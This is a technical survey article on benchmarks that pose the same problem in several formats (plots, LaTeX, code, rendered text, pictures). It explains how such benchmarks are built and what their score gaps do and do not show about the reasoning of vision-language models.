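# Benchmarks that pose the same problem in several input formats: separating reasoning from format effects in language and vision models

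## Why evaluators pose one problem in several formats

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Most benchmarks present each question in one form, but some present the same problem in two or more, such as a picture and a line of text, and the model answers each version separately. Evaluators build these benchmarks to find out how much a model's success depends on the problem's format.

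Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *IsoBench*, asked models whether a function is even (its graph is a mirror image across the vertical axis), odd (the graph looks the same after a half-turn about the origin) or neither. One of their functions is a fraction whose denominator contains only even powers of x and a constant. In LaTeX, the markup language that mathematicians use for formulas, its numerator reads

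`7x^6 - 3x^5 + x^2 - 21.76`

In SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, the same numerator becomes

`7*x**6 - 3*x**5 + x**2 - 21.76`

In the third version, the model gets only a plot of the curve. The function is neither even nor odd, because replacing x with −x changes the sign of only the x⁵ term. GPT-4 made that substitution on the LaTeX version and answered correctly. GPT-4V, the variant that accepts images, described the plotted curve as symmetric about the vertical axis and answered "even". The asymmetry is slight and shows only near the top corners of the plot.

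If the benchmark had contained only the plot, it would have recorded one wrong answer with two possible explanations. The model may have misread the curve and then reasoned soundly from the misreading, or it may have read the curve correctly and failed to apply the definition of an even function. GPT-4V's written explanation suggests that it misread the curve, since it stated the definition correctly, but evaluators could not have inferred this from the score alone. Testing only the formula would also have been insufficient, because success with symbols is not evidence that a model can recognise symmetry in a plot.

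A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In another IsoBench example, Claude 3 correctly called a function convex (curving upward), but it had wrongly classified the −log x term as concave and then argued that a different term would dominate for large x. The caption describes the reasoning as correct, and an automatic grader would also have marked the answer correct.

Across all 384 even-or-odd problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 77.1% on LaTeX, 67.7% on SymPy code and 56.3% on plots. The two text scores differ by more than nine points, so performance varies between text formats as well as between text and images. A *problem instance* is the function together with its one correct answer. The plot, the LaTeX string and the line of code are three *representations* of it. The *modality* is the channel by which the input reaches the model, either text or image, so LaTeX and SymPy share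 a modality. A *format effect* is a change in the model's answers that the representation causes while the problem instance stays fixed.

### How text and images reach the model

A benchmark item consists of an instruction, the content of the problem, a reference answer and a rule for marking. Before the model receives the text, a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token, and an unusual word several. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token and uses the resulting sequence to predict the next tokens one at a time. The cuts may not match the units of a specialist notation, so a model can misread text too. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) traced some wrong answers on text input to the tokenizer, which had split strings that encode chess positions or molecules.

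A vision-language model needs extra machinery, since a picture has no words to look up. As *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, the usual design has a vision encoder, which turns the image into a sequence of vectors; a projector, which converts those vectors to the size and kind that the language model expects; and the language model itself. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, a model from Google:

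- The image measures 896 by 896 pixels. The model divides it into *patches*, squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches.
- The vision encoder produces one vector for each patch.
- Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens, one for every square of 56 by 56 pixels.
- A linear projection brings these to the width of the language model's own vectors, and they go into the prompt.

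Other models vary the middle steps. In Qwen3-VL, a small neural network merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and larger images produce more tokens (Qwen, 2025). The last step hardly varies. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) note in *A failure of Imagination* that Qwen 2.5 VL processes image and word vectors in the same way, in one sequence. The more recent Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video rather than on text first, but it also inserts visual tokens among language tokens, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). Developers of closed commercial models keep most of these details secret.

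The plot and the formula reach the same language model by different routes. If the answers differ, the encoder may have lost a faint asymmetry in the plot through averaging, or the language model may have mishandled the vectors it received. Fu and colleagues suspected the encoding. They suggested that visual tokens summarise the broad features of an image too coarsely for detailed work on plots, but they did not test this hypothesis.

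*Chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, either because the prompt asks for them or because the model does so by default after training. *Optical character recognition* (OCR) means converting text in an image into characters. An evaluator can test a model's OCR by having it transcribe the image before it solves the problem.

### Why separate text and image benchmarks do not settle the matter

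It would be cheaper to take an existing text benchmark and an existing image benchmark and compare a model's scores. Tang and colleagues call the trouble with this "confounding by modality": the problems change along with the format. Let A be the set of text problems and B the set of image problems. The difference in scores then splits exactly into two parts:

(text score on A − image score on B) = (text score on A − text score on B) + (text score on B − image score on B)

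Only the last bracket is a format effect. The bracket before it compares two sets of problems in the same format, and its value may be large, small or negative. We can't tell which from ordinary benchmarks, because nobody has put the B problems into text.

The same trouble arises within a single benchmark when only some of its problems have figures. *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida et al., 2026) uses problems from the Kangaroo contest for schoolchildren, and every capable model did better on the problems without figures. That result does not show how the models would have done on the same problems in the other format.

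Torres-Camps and colleagues had a partial control. Students who sat the 2024 contest found the figure problems easier, which the researchers take as evidence that the models' trouble with figures does not come from harder problems. This inference assumes that problems that are hard for a twelve-year-old are also hard for a model, but the same study found no significant correlation between the reasoning abilities of the models and those of the students.

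Another difficulty is that many items in image benchmarks hardly need the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the question text, with eight sampled answers to each item, reached 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. Sometimes the wording revealed the answer, and sometimes general knowledge was enough. For example, *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) shows an MMMU question that a model can answer from what it knows about artists. Lucky guesses account for part of those percentages, so the share of items that need no image must be lower. Even so, a score on such a benchmark reflects both the ability to interpret images and prior knowledge, in unknown proportions.

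### The matched design

To measure how much format affects a model's answers, an evaluator presents each problem in every format, runs the same model on all versions, and compares the answers problem by problem. Difficulty and subject matter are the same across versions, so they cannot explain differences in the answers. *MIRROR* (2026) does this for geometry, with one version that states lengths and relations in words, one that leaves them in the figure, and one that gives both the words and the figure. A model often solved a problem in one version and failed it in another.

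Posing the same problem in several formats can also separate explanations that a single format cannot distinguish. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tests whether models correct a false statement planted in their own reasoning when they are given the evidence to do so. When a model fails to correct the statement from an image, the cause could be a general tendency to accept what it has already written or a particular difficulty in checking against images. The experimenters therefore planted the same false statement in two versions of each item, one with the image and one with text in its place. On questions about everyday scenes, nine of the ten models recovered significantly more often from text, and the average advantage was 35.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 40% of the time from images and 95% from text. The tendency to accept earlier text also contributes, since one model recovered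 only 61% of the time even from text, but for most models the image was the larger obstacle.

Everything else in the prompt also has to stay fixed, which can be difficult in practice. Fu and colleagues state that their prompts share the same instructions across representations. Yet in the sample prompts they print for the function above, they request an answer in JSON, a structured data format, in the LaTeX version and a detailed explanation based on observation of the plot in the plot version. This difference may have no effect, but the scores cannot show whether a gap between the versions comes from the representation or the instructions.

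Familiarity is even harder to equalise. If a well-known text question was in the training data, the model may have memorised the text without ever being trained on an image of it. For this reason, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) wrote new systems of equations for *Same Content, Different Answers*. Gemma-3 12B still did better on these with text (84.0%) than with images (76.0%), so memorisation doesn't fully explain its higher scores with text. Phi-4 had done much better with text on the established benchmarks, but on the new equations it scored higher with images (17.3%) than with text (13.3%).

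### Rendered text and distinct notation

One of the two kinds of matched set is *rendered text*, in which the image is a picture of the words. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave models each question both as ordinary text and as black print on a white canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels. The symbols are the same in both versions, so the comparison mainly tests whether a model can read them from pixels and then work as well as it would from tokens. Models still differ widely on this. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,500 questions in both forms, and switching from text to images lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 1.6 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 11.7.

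In *distinct notation*, text and image use different symbol systems, as the formula and the plot do. SEAM pairs the one-line code for a chess position with a picture of the board, and does the same for molecules, music and graphs. These pairs mainly test whether a model can reach the same conclusion from symbols and from a spatial layout.

Tang and colleagues argue that the other family, benchmarks of rendered text, falls short of this. They write that these benchmarks "mainly evaluate symbol recognition", because the picture contains only what the text already states. A model's failure would therefore indicate little more than poor symbol recognition.

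Others reply that content is easy to hold constant when the image is rendered text, because both versions contain the same string and a transcription test shows whether the model read it. Van Sprang and colleagues ran that test on every question, then compared answers only on the questions each model had transcribed perfectly. The disagreements between formats barely shrank, so symbol recognition cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5-mini, the most consistent of the 15 models, gave the same answer to the text, image and mixed versions of 90.7% of the questions it had read correctly, the same percentage as for all questions.

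That result seems to me to refute the strong form of SEAM's objection, but not the weaker form, which is that rendered text cannot show whether a model understands a diagram. Rendering text also introduces a confound, because the same words can vary in appearance. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of font alone could change accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points.

Distinct notation has the opposite weakness, because it changes the channel and the symbol system together. When a model does worse on the plot than on the LaTeX string, either change could be responsible. Adding a picture of the LaTeX formula as a third version would help separate the two effects.

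Images are sometimes easier for models than text. Singh and colleagues had models count the rectangles and trapeziums in either a finished drawing or the short program that draws it, with the program's lines shuffled. Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral did far better with the drawing. The researchers had deliberately chosen a task and models that would produce this gap, and they set aside a third model, LLaVA, which did no better with the drawing. The result shows that two versions of a problem can specify exactly the same shapes and still differ greatly in difficulty, but not that drawings are easier for models in general.

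Before a score gap between versions can count as evidence about reasoning, an evaluator needs to check four things. The first is whether the versions carry the same information, since an asymmetry in a function's formula may be too faint to see in its plot. The second is whether they take the same work to solve, since one may require looking at a curve and the other a line of algebra. The third is which items the benchmark's makers kept and which they discarded. The fourth is what a model would score by guessing, which is one in three when the choices are even, odd and neither.

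## How matched problem sets are constructed

How well a matched set passes these four checks depends largely on how its makers produced the second version of each problem. A program can write every version from one formula or convert a standard notation into a picture. When a figure has no standard notation, a person can describe it in words. Makers who start from ordinary text can turn it into an image or replace some of the words with pictures.

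Fu and colleagues write each item in IsoBench as

(P, {R₁, …, Rₘ})

where P is the instruction, in plain English, and R₁ to Rₘ are the representations. A prompt consists of P and one of the Rs. For the function in the previous section, P contains the definitions of even and odd functions and the request to choose an answer. R₁ is the plot, R₂ the LaTeX formula and R₃ the SymPy code, so m = 3. The correct answer is the same for every R, and P should stay the same too.

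IsoBench has 1,887 items: 896 on functions, 384 on graphs, 457 on chess, and 150 on physics and chemistry. Building them required three different methods.

### Generating every version from one symbolic source

For the function problems, a program samples a function, writes it in LaTeX and SymPy, and plots it with the Python library matplotlib. The way the program builds the function also determines the answer.

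For the even-or-odd task, Fu and colleagues sampled quotients of two polynomials and extracted their even and odd parts. The even part of a function f is [f(x) + f(−x)]/2, and the odd part is [f(x) − f(−x)]/2. For example, (x³ + x²)/(x² + 1) is neither even nor odd, but its even part is x²/(x² + 1) and its odd part is x³/(x² + 1).

The convexity task is built in a similar way. The program adds up terms of the form xᵖ, |x|, −log x and exp x, each multiplied by a weight. A sum of convex functions with positive weights is convex, and reversing the sign of every term makes it concave. The prompt also gives the domain, since a term such as x³ is convex only for positive x. In the remaining task, the model counts the points, always two or three, at which a function made of straight segments changes slope.

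These tasks have seven classes (even, odd, neither, convex, concave, two breakpoints, three breakpoints) with 128 functions each, for a total of 896. The researchers then looked through the plots and kept those in which the property was clearly visible, so even this largely automatic method includes some manual filtering.

A graph, in the sense used here, is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. IsoBench gives each graph problem in three forms:

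- a drawing made with NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, in a randomly chosen style
- an adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every node and a nonzero entry wherever an edge joins two nodes
- a story, in which the nodes might be cities and the question is whether one can drive from one to another.

There are three graph tasks with 128 problems each. In the connectivity task, the model decides whether a route exists between two nodes. The program joins each pair of nodes with the same probability p and picks the two query nodes at random. If p is high, almost every pair of nodes is connected, and a model could score well by always answering "yes". Fu and colleagues therefore balanced the set so that exactly half of the query pairs are connected.

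The isomorphism task needs a different safeguard. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. To make an isomorphic pair, the program takes a graph G with adjacency matrix A_G, picks a random reordering of the nodes, and applies it to the rows and columns:

A_H = Π A_G Πᵀ

Here Π is the permutation matrix that carries out the reordering. The program makes 64 pairs this way, and for the other 64 it samples the two graphs separately. Both graphs in every pair have the same number of nodes and edges, so that a model can't reject a pair just by counting nodes or edges. For example, a path through four nodes and a star with three arms could form a pair, since each has four nodes and three edges, but they are not isomorphic.

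Equal counts do not block every shortcut. Three edges meet at one node in the star, while no node in the path has more than two. Comparing these numbers can validly show that two graphs differ, but takes much less work than searching for a way to match the nodes.

In the maximum-flow task, the model finds the most that can flow from a source node to a sink node when each edge has a random whole-number capacity from 0 to 9. The graphs have only three to five nodes because the task is hard.

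One of the sample prompts for this task shows how P can go wrong. It contains an adjacency matrix and no drawing, yet it describes the capacities as "colored in green", which makes sense only for a drawing. The error probably does little harm, but it shows that generating the representations automatically does not guarantee that the instructions fit them. Drawings can also be misleading, since an edge that passes behind an unrelated node may look like two edges that meet there.

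### Converting between standard notations

Some fields already have both a text notation and a visual one, so a benchmark maker can convert existing material from one to the other. SEAM consists entirely of such pairs. It has 16 tasks with 200 items each, for a total of 3,200 four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Field | Text notation | Picture | Conversion tool | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
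| Chess | FEN, a one-line code for a position | Board diagram | python-chess | Find a fork, pick the legal move, solve a puzzle, evaluate a position |
| Chemistry | SMILES, a string of atoms and bonds | Structural diagram | RDKit | Count carbons, count hydrogens, find the molecular weight, match a description |
| Music | ABC notation, with letters for notes | Sheet music | Music21 | Count a given note, count measures, name the musical form, find a rhythm |
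| Graphs | Adjacency matrix | Drawing of nodes and edges | NetworkX | Find a cycle, count paths, find a valid path, give the order of a breadth-first search |

Tang and colleagues followed three principles. The first is that both versions must use an established notation rather than one invented for the test. This rules out many subjects, such as street photographs, which have no standard text notation. It also means that people in the field use both forms, so a model that handles only one has a practical weakness.

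The second principle is faithful conversion, which in practice means that well-tested software does the work. In the carbon-counting task, for instance, one of the molecules is

`Nc1nccc(Oc2cc(F)ccc2F)c1I`

where each lower-case c is a carbon atom in a ring. RDKit, a chemistry library, reads the string, counts 11 carbons and draws the diagram. The text, the picture and the correct answer all come from the same string.

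Software cannot compute every answer. Descriptions of what a molecule does come from an existing dataset, ChemQA, and the best moves in the chess puzzles come from the database of the chess site Lichess. These answers are only as reliable as their sources.

Faithful conversion also requires attention to layout. A FEN string includes a letter for the player who moves next, which an ordinary board diagram does not show. Tang and colleagues turn the board around when it is Black's move and print the coordinates along its edges, so the orientation shows whose turn it is. The picture sometimes lacks other details from the string, such as whether a player may still castle. Sheet music is often much wider than it is tall, and a model that resizes images automatically could distort it, so the researchers added white margins to make it square. The main text of their paper says all images are 400 by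 400 pixels, but the appendix gives 600 by 600 for music. Anyone rebuilding the set would need to find out which is right, because small notes are harder to read at the lower resolution.

The third principle is that a model must be able to solve every item from either version alone. Many image benchmarks split the necessary facts between the figure and the caption, so a text-only version would be unanswerable. SEAM follows this principle by beginning the text prompt with the notation and the image prompt with the picture. The rest of the prompt is identical, including the question, the options and the request to reason step by step. Another version contains both the notation and the picture.

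The chess problems in IsoBench also rely on conversion, but into more formats. Fu and colleagues took 257 finished games and 200 puzzles from Lichess and gave each position as a board image and in three text notations: FEN, PGN, and a list of the pieces with their squares. PGN records every move from the start of the game, so it contains information that nobody could recover from a picture of the final board.

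Conversion makes new items easy to produce. Lichess alone has more than 4.8 million puzzles, so new ones can replace old SEAM questions that leak into training data. But a model may already have seen a public puzzle or molecule during training, perhaps in only one of the two notations. This risk is much lower for randomly generated functions and graphs.

### Describing figures by hand

A physics question may come with a sketch of two magnets or a circuit, for which no converter exists. IsoBench has 150 questions of this kind, 75 in physics and 75 in chemistry. Fu and colleagues took 110 of them from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, choosing only those whose answers depend on the figure. They added 40 new questions, which introduced electric circuits, organic compounds and chemical equations.

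GPT-4 wrote the first descriptions of the figures, but it often included reasoning and outside knowledge, which inflated scores on the text version. Suppose a question asks which of two pairs of magnets attracts more strongly. A description that gives the magnets' sizes and distances is a fair substitute for the figure, but one that adds that the closer pair pulls harder reveals the answer.

Descriptions written by models can also leave out too much. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues had models describe an image and then answer from their own description. For a question about magnets, Claude 3's description included the distance between them but not their sizes, though the answer depended on both.

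One of the researchers wrote all 150 descriptions by hand, with instructions to describe only what the figure shows. This removes the obvious hints, but the writer still has to choose which of the figure's many details to mention. Someone who knows the question will naturally choose the relevant ones. Finding those details is part of what the image version tests, so the text version may be easier even if every sentence in it is a plain description. Having a second person redraw each figure from the description alone would help expose omissions, but it would not show whether the choice of details had made the problem easier.

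### Rendering text as an image

REST avoids this difficulty because its images contain the words of the question. Van Sprang and colleagues took questions from three existing benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). They left out questions longer than 800 characters, because a model might misread long passages, and questions with LaTeX code, because a formula has more than one correct transcription. They printed the rest in a plain black typeface, DejaVu Sans, on a white background at 200 dots per inch.

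Each question appears in three versions. The text version presents everything as text, and the image version puts everything in the picture, including the answer options. In IsoBench and SEAM, by contrast, the question itself always stays in text. In the mixed version, multiple-choice problems show the question as an image and the options as text, while arithmetic problems show the background facts as an image and the final question as text. This division is somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers also tried swapping the two parts, and neither arrangement was consistently easier. A fourth prompt tells the model to transcribe the image without solving the problem.

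To rule out memorisation, van Sprang and colleagues wrote SOEBENCH, a set of 150 puzzles built from new systems of equations. Fifty puzzles have three unknowns, 50 have four and 50 have five. A puzzle with n unknowns has n clues and a final equation to evaluate. Every unknown is a whole number from 1 to 9, and the coefficients run from 1 to 3.

One of their sample clues is 2A + B = 15, which has five solutions in that range. If the other clues were A + C = 10 and B + C = 7, only A = 6, B = 3 and C = 4 would fit all three. The answer to the final equation, 3B − A + 2C = ?, would then be 11. The researchers checked that each puzzle has exactly one solution. A computer can do this easily because five unknowns allow only 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations. The puzzles use only digits, the letters A to E and basic operators, so a model has few chances to misread them. In the mixed version, the clues are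 an image and the final equation is text.

A harder variant, REST+, tests whether the appearance of the words matters. It has 1,085 MMLU questions, each with one text version and ten images. Nine images cover every combination of three fonts and three resolutions, and the tenth is in colour. The researchers confirmed by eye that the text was legible even at the lowest resolution. Each question takes 21 runs because the model answers the text version once and both transcribes and solves each image in separate runs.

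The surrounding prompt differs slightly between versions, even if the problem's wording is the same. In the sample prompts for multiple-choice questions, the example of a correctly formatted reply ends with the letter A in the text version, C in the image version and B in the mixed version. A capable model should ignore the example's letter, but weak models sometimes copy examples, as DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny did when transcribing the SOEBENCH equations. Such a model could give three different answers because of the example letters rather than the images.

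### Replacing words with pictures

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary text questions into questions with pictures of objects in the middle of their sentences. A picture of a card, for example, tests whether the model recognises the object, whereas a picture of the word "card" would test reading. The benchmark has 1,516 questions from MMLU with 6,946 pictures, an average of about 4.6 per question.

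Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash first picked out words and phrases that a picture could replace, mostly concrete nouns. It skipped numbers, verbs and abstract ideas. A Gemini image generator then drew each one, and three filters followed:

- Gemini-2.0-Flash judged whether each picture could stand in for its word without changing the meaning of the sentence.
- It answered each question with the chosen words deleted. The question stayed only if the model had been right with the words and was wrong without them, which shows that the words matter.
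- It wrote a caption for each picture and answered the question with the captions in place of the pictures. The question stayed only if the answer was still correct.

Two people, one of whom co-wrote the paper, then looked at 213 of the pictures and chose the intended concept from four options. They were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. Hua and colleagues say the wrong options were easy to rule out, which would make these scores too high, yet they call the estimate conservative for this reason.

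All 42 models in the study were less accurate with pictures than with words. The gap averaged 19.6 percentage points and ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B.

Hua and colleagues ran two control experiments to find out why accuracy drops with pictures. Pictures make the input much longer, so the first experiment gave nine models the original text plus blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the text score, which rules out length as the main cause. The second experiment replaced each word with an image of the printed word. GPT-4.1 scored 92.5% with text, 90.6% with printed words and 76.1% with pictures, so most of its loss came from difficulty recognising what the pictures stood for. Six other models followed the same pattern. LLaVA-OV-7B instead fell from 71.0% with text to 31.5% with printed words, and only slightly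 further, to 30.1%, with pictures. InternVL3-1B, another weak model, behaved similarly, so the cause of the drop can differ between models.

Models trained to reason at length before they answer had an average gap of 10.1 points, against 25.5 for the others. Many of the reasoning models are also stronger in general, which could explain part of the difference. In a fairer comparison, between two versions of the same model, the gap was 18.4 points for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B and 10.9 for its reasoning version. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step had no consistent effect. Ten times as much training computation was associated with a gap only about 2.8 points smaller.

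The size of the gap also depends on which pictures the benchmark's makers choose. For 376 questions, Hua and colleagues compared generated pictures with pictures retrieved from a large web collection. Models scored 4.6 points higher on average with the generated ones, which usually show the object without distracting surroundings.

The choice of filtering model also affects the results. A question enters the benchmark only if Gemini-2.0-Flash answers its text version correctly, but no filter requires a correct answer from the pictures. This may raise the text scores of similar models and so widen the gap between their text and picture scores, although discarding unclear pictures has the opposite effect. When the researchers repeated two of the filters with GPT-5-mini, nine models kept the same ranking, but the gap for Gemini-3-Flash rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, so the ranking is more reliable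 than the exact figures.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is not specific to MMLU. On 73 arithmetic word problems with pictures, the nine models' gaps correlated almost perfectly with their gaps on the main benchmark (r = 0.98). In the comparison with SEAM, models that scored high on one benchmark generally scored high on the other, but their gaps were unrelated (r = −0.03). Only eight models were tested on both, too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a model's gap on everyday objects is a poor predictor of its gap on chess boards and molecules.

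Hua and colleagues also used the method to train Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing words with pictures in 116,722 training examples. Afterwards, the gap between the model's accuracy with text and with pictures was 16.7 points, compared with 26.8 after training on the same examples in plain text and 23.2 with neither kind of training. Its accuracy on text did not fall. In a second model, InternVL3-8B, the gap fell from 30.3 to 23.0 points, almost entirely because accuracy with pictures rose. At least part of the gap therefore comes from what models are trained on. However, the benefit may not extend to very different images, and the researchers warn that training on natural pictures may not help with images of text.

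The methods have different strengths, and each can leak hints or lose information in its own way:

| Method | What it guarantees | Where it can leak or lose information |
|---|---|---|
| Generate from a symbolic source (IsoBench functions and graphs) | Every version comes from one object with a known answer | Plots can hide faint features, and drawings can make edges ambiguous |
| Convert between standard notations (SEAM, IsoBench chess) | Both versions follow an established standard, and others can repeat the conversion | One notation may contain details that the other lacks, and public source material may be in the training data |
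| Describe by hand (IsoBench science) | Figures without a standard notation get a text version | The writer may omit a necessary detail, or give a hint by choosing only the relevant ones |
| Render text as an image (REST, SOEBENCH) | Both versions contain the same words, and a transcription shows whether the model read them | Small or blurred print can lose characters, and models may have memorised older questions as text |
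| Replace words with pictures (TokenSwap) | The rest of the question and the correct answer stay the same | A picture may suggest the wrong word or add irrelevant detail, and the filtering model influences which questions remain |

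## When two representations carry the same information

Two versions of a problem can be called equivalent if each can be converted into the other, or if each contains enough information to answer the question. Benchmark designers tend to claim convertibility, which is the stronger property, although most comparisons need only the weaker one.

### Isomorphism and task-sufficiency

Fu and colleagues write that the representations in IsoBench are "ideally" *isomorphic*. For any two of them, Rᵢ and Rⱼ, there should be a bijective function φ such that

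φ(Rᵢ) = Rⱼ

A function is bijective when it pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of another and leaves none unpaired, so it can be reversed. If plots and formulas were isomorphic, someone given only one could produce the other.

The definition is meaningful only if the same φ must work for every problem in the set. For any single plot and any single formula, some function sends one to the other, even if the formula describes a different curve. With a shared φ, two kinds of representation are isomorphic if any two problem instances look identical in one exactly when they look identical in the other.

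A representation R is *task-sufficient* if R and the instruction P together determine the correct answer, meaning that there is a function g such that g(P, R) is the correct answer for every problem instance in the set. R is not sufficient if two instances have the same P and R but different answers.

The function g may draw on general knowledge. In SEAM's hydrogen-counting task, a molecule's text string and its diagram both leave out most of the hydrogen atoms. Both versions are still sufficient, because a chemist can work out the number from the rules of valence, which fix how many bonds each atom forms.

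Neither property implies the other, as two small cases show:

- **Isomorphic but not sufficient.** A picture of a chessboard and a list of the pieces with their squares convert into each other without loss. If the question is whose turn it is, neither version usually contains the answer.
- **Sufficient but not isomorphic.** The formula C₈H₇Cl and a diagram of the molecule both show that it has one chlorine atom. Nobody can redraw the diagram from the formula, because three chlorostyrenes, which differ only in where the chlorine sits on the ring, share it.

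If R₁ is sufficient and R₂ is isomorphic to it, then R₂ is also sufficient, because a solver could convert R₂ into R₁ and apply g. An evaluator who has shown that the two are isomorphic therefore needs to check only one of them for sufficiency.

For most comparisons, each version only needs to contain enough information to solve the problem. Missing information then can't explain a wrong answer, and the versions can still differ in irrelevant details, such as the colour of a line. But meeting this requirement doesn't show that the versions take the same amount of work to solve.

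### The round-trip test

To check for isomorphism, evaluators usually convert R₁ into R₂, convert the result back, and compare it with the original. If the two match for every item, R₂ has kept everything in R₁. They then repeat the test starting from R₂, since R₂ may contain information that R₁ lacks. LaTeX and SymPy should pass in both directions, apart from trivial changes such as the order of terms, because `7x^6` and `7*x**6` specify the same term.

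The program that converts back must receive only the input that the model will receive. For example, an image file may store the original formula as hidden text, and a converter that reads this text would pass the test without using the visible image. A failed round trip doesn't prove that the representation lost information, because the converter may have made an error.

To test task-sufficiency, the evaluator instead looks for a collision, meaning two problem instances with the same question and the same representation but different answers. One collision refutes sufficiency for the set, but finding none among a few hundred items is weaker evidence, because a larger set might contain one.

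### Formulas and plots

No plot can pass the round-trip test for formulas in general. An image of fixed size has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible colours, so only finitely many such images exist. There are infinitely many functions, so some different functions must produce the same image. For instance, changing a constant in the seventh decimal place would move a curve by far less than a pixel. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that mapping a plot back to its exact function can be difficult. They kept only plots with a clearly visible property, which amounts to aiming for task-sufficiency.

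If a benchmark can include any function, a plot is not always enough to determine whether a function is even. Adding a tiny odd term to an even function changes the correct answer from "even" to "neither" but can leave every pixel of the plot unchanged. A visible asymmetry can therefore show that a function is not even, but no plot can show that a function is exactly even. Plots are sufficient only if the benchmark excludes functions that are almost but not exactly symmetric. Whether IsoBench does so depends on how its plots were selected.

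The function that GPT-4V misjudged in the first section is a good test of how visible an asymmetry has to be:

f(x) = (7x⁶ − 3x⁵ + x² − 21.76) / (2x⁶ + 4x⁴ + 3x² + 11.34)

Only the x⁵ term changes sign when −x replaces x, so subtracting cancels everything else:

f(x) − f(−x) = −6x⁵ / (2x⁶ + 4x⁴ + 3x² + 11.34)

This difference would be zero everywhere if the function were even. The function is not odd either, since f(0) is about −1.92 and any odd function defined at zero equals zero there.

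Suppose the plot runs from x = −10 to x = 10 and the vertical axis just fits the curve, which then spans about 5.5 units, from −1.92 to 3.58. The two sides compare as follows:

| x | f(x) | f(−x) | Difference | Share of plot height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.824 | −0.529 | −0.295 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.552 | 2.444 | −0.892 | 16% |
| 10 | 3.284 | 3.578 | −0.294 | 5% |

The difference is greatest near x = 2.1, but the curve is steep there, and readers notice a sideways shift more readily than a vertical gap. The right arm reaches a height of 1.55 at x = 2, and the left arm reaches it at about x = −1.57, a shift of 0.43, which is only 2% of the plot's width. The curve is nearly flat at the far ends, so a careful reader could compare their heights and notice that the left end is higher.

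Other axis ranges would hide the asymmetry. For large x the difference shrinks roughly as −3/x, so in a plot from −100 to 100 the ends would differ by 0.03, or about half a percent of the height. The sideways shift near the centre would be about 0.2% of the width. Most readers would call that curve even. Zooming in on −0.1 to 0.1 would also hide the asymmetry, because near zero the difference shrinks with the fifth power of x. Even with the vertical axis stretched to fit, the difference would be only about 0.1% of the plot's height.

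Whether a plot of the formula is sufficient thus depends on the choice of axes. The image must also remain sufficient after the model has processed it. In Gemma 3, for example, five percent of the image's height is about 45 pixels, so the difference at the ends of the curve would fit inside the 56-pixel square that one visual token covers. The model may still preserve the asymmetry, because a token can encode detail within its square, but the margin is small.

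Sometimes the formula contains less information than the plot. The formula x³ alone does not determine whether the function is convex, because the answer depends on the domain. A plot drawn only over positive x settles the question by showing the domain. Fu and colleagues store the domain in a separate field of their released data and recommend including it in the prompt. If someone reuses the formulas without that field, the text version of some items will not contain enough information to answer the question.

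### Molecules and graphs

The round-trip test needs adjusting when a notation has several ways to write the same thing. In SMILES, `CCO` and `OCC` both stand for ethanol, because the molecule can be written from either end. If a program draws `OCC` and reads the drawing back as `CCO`, the strings differ, but no chemical information is lost.

The solution is a *canonical form*, the one string that a fixed rule selects for each molecule. The evaluator converts both the original and the returned string to canonical form before comparing them. The two notations then have the molecule itself in common, but neither preserves the exact string or drawing that an item began with.

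A graph's adjacency matrix does not specify where the nodes sit on the page, so the same matrix can be drawn in endless ways. If the nodes in a drawing are unlabelled, the drawing can also match several matrices. For example, a path through four unlabelled nodes has 12 different matrices, depending on how the reader numbers the nodes. The layout and numbering do not affect the answers to questions about cycles or connections, provided that the drawing is legible and the question identifies the nodes it asks about.

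Two representations that carry the same information may still affect a model differently. *Visual Graph Arena* presents graphs in different layouts to test whether models can reason about a graph regardless of how it is drawn. One of the layouts is planar, meaning that no edges cross.

Tang and colleagues ran a smaller check of this kind on two Qwen2.5-VL models. Changing the resolution of the chess diagrams shifted accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, turning the boards black and white shifted it by at most 3.1, and rotating the molecules by 180 degrees shifted it by at most 1.9. They conclude that models respond mainly to a picture's content rather than its superficial features.

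That conclusion holds for the pictures they changed, but the check did not cover sheet music or new layouts for the graphs. Redrawing is most likely to matter for graphs, since Tang and colleagues found that models invented edges when the boundary between two image patches fell near a crossing. A stable score is also weak evidence that two versions carry the same information, because changing the colours will not reveal that a fact is missing from every rendering.

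### Figures described in words

IsoBench's science questions describe each figure in a few sentences, which is too little to reconstruct it. Realistically, a description can only be expected to give enough information to answer the question, and some of the examples that Fu and colleagues print don't.

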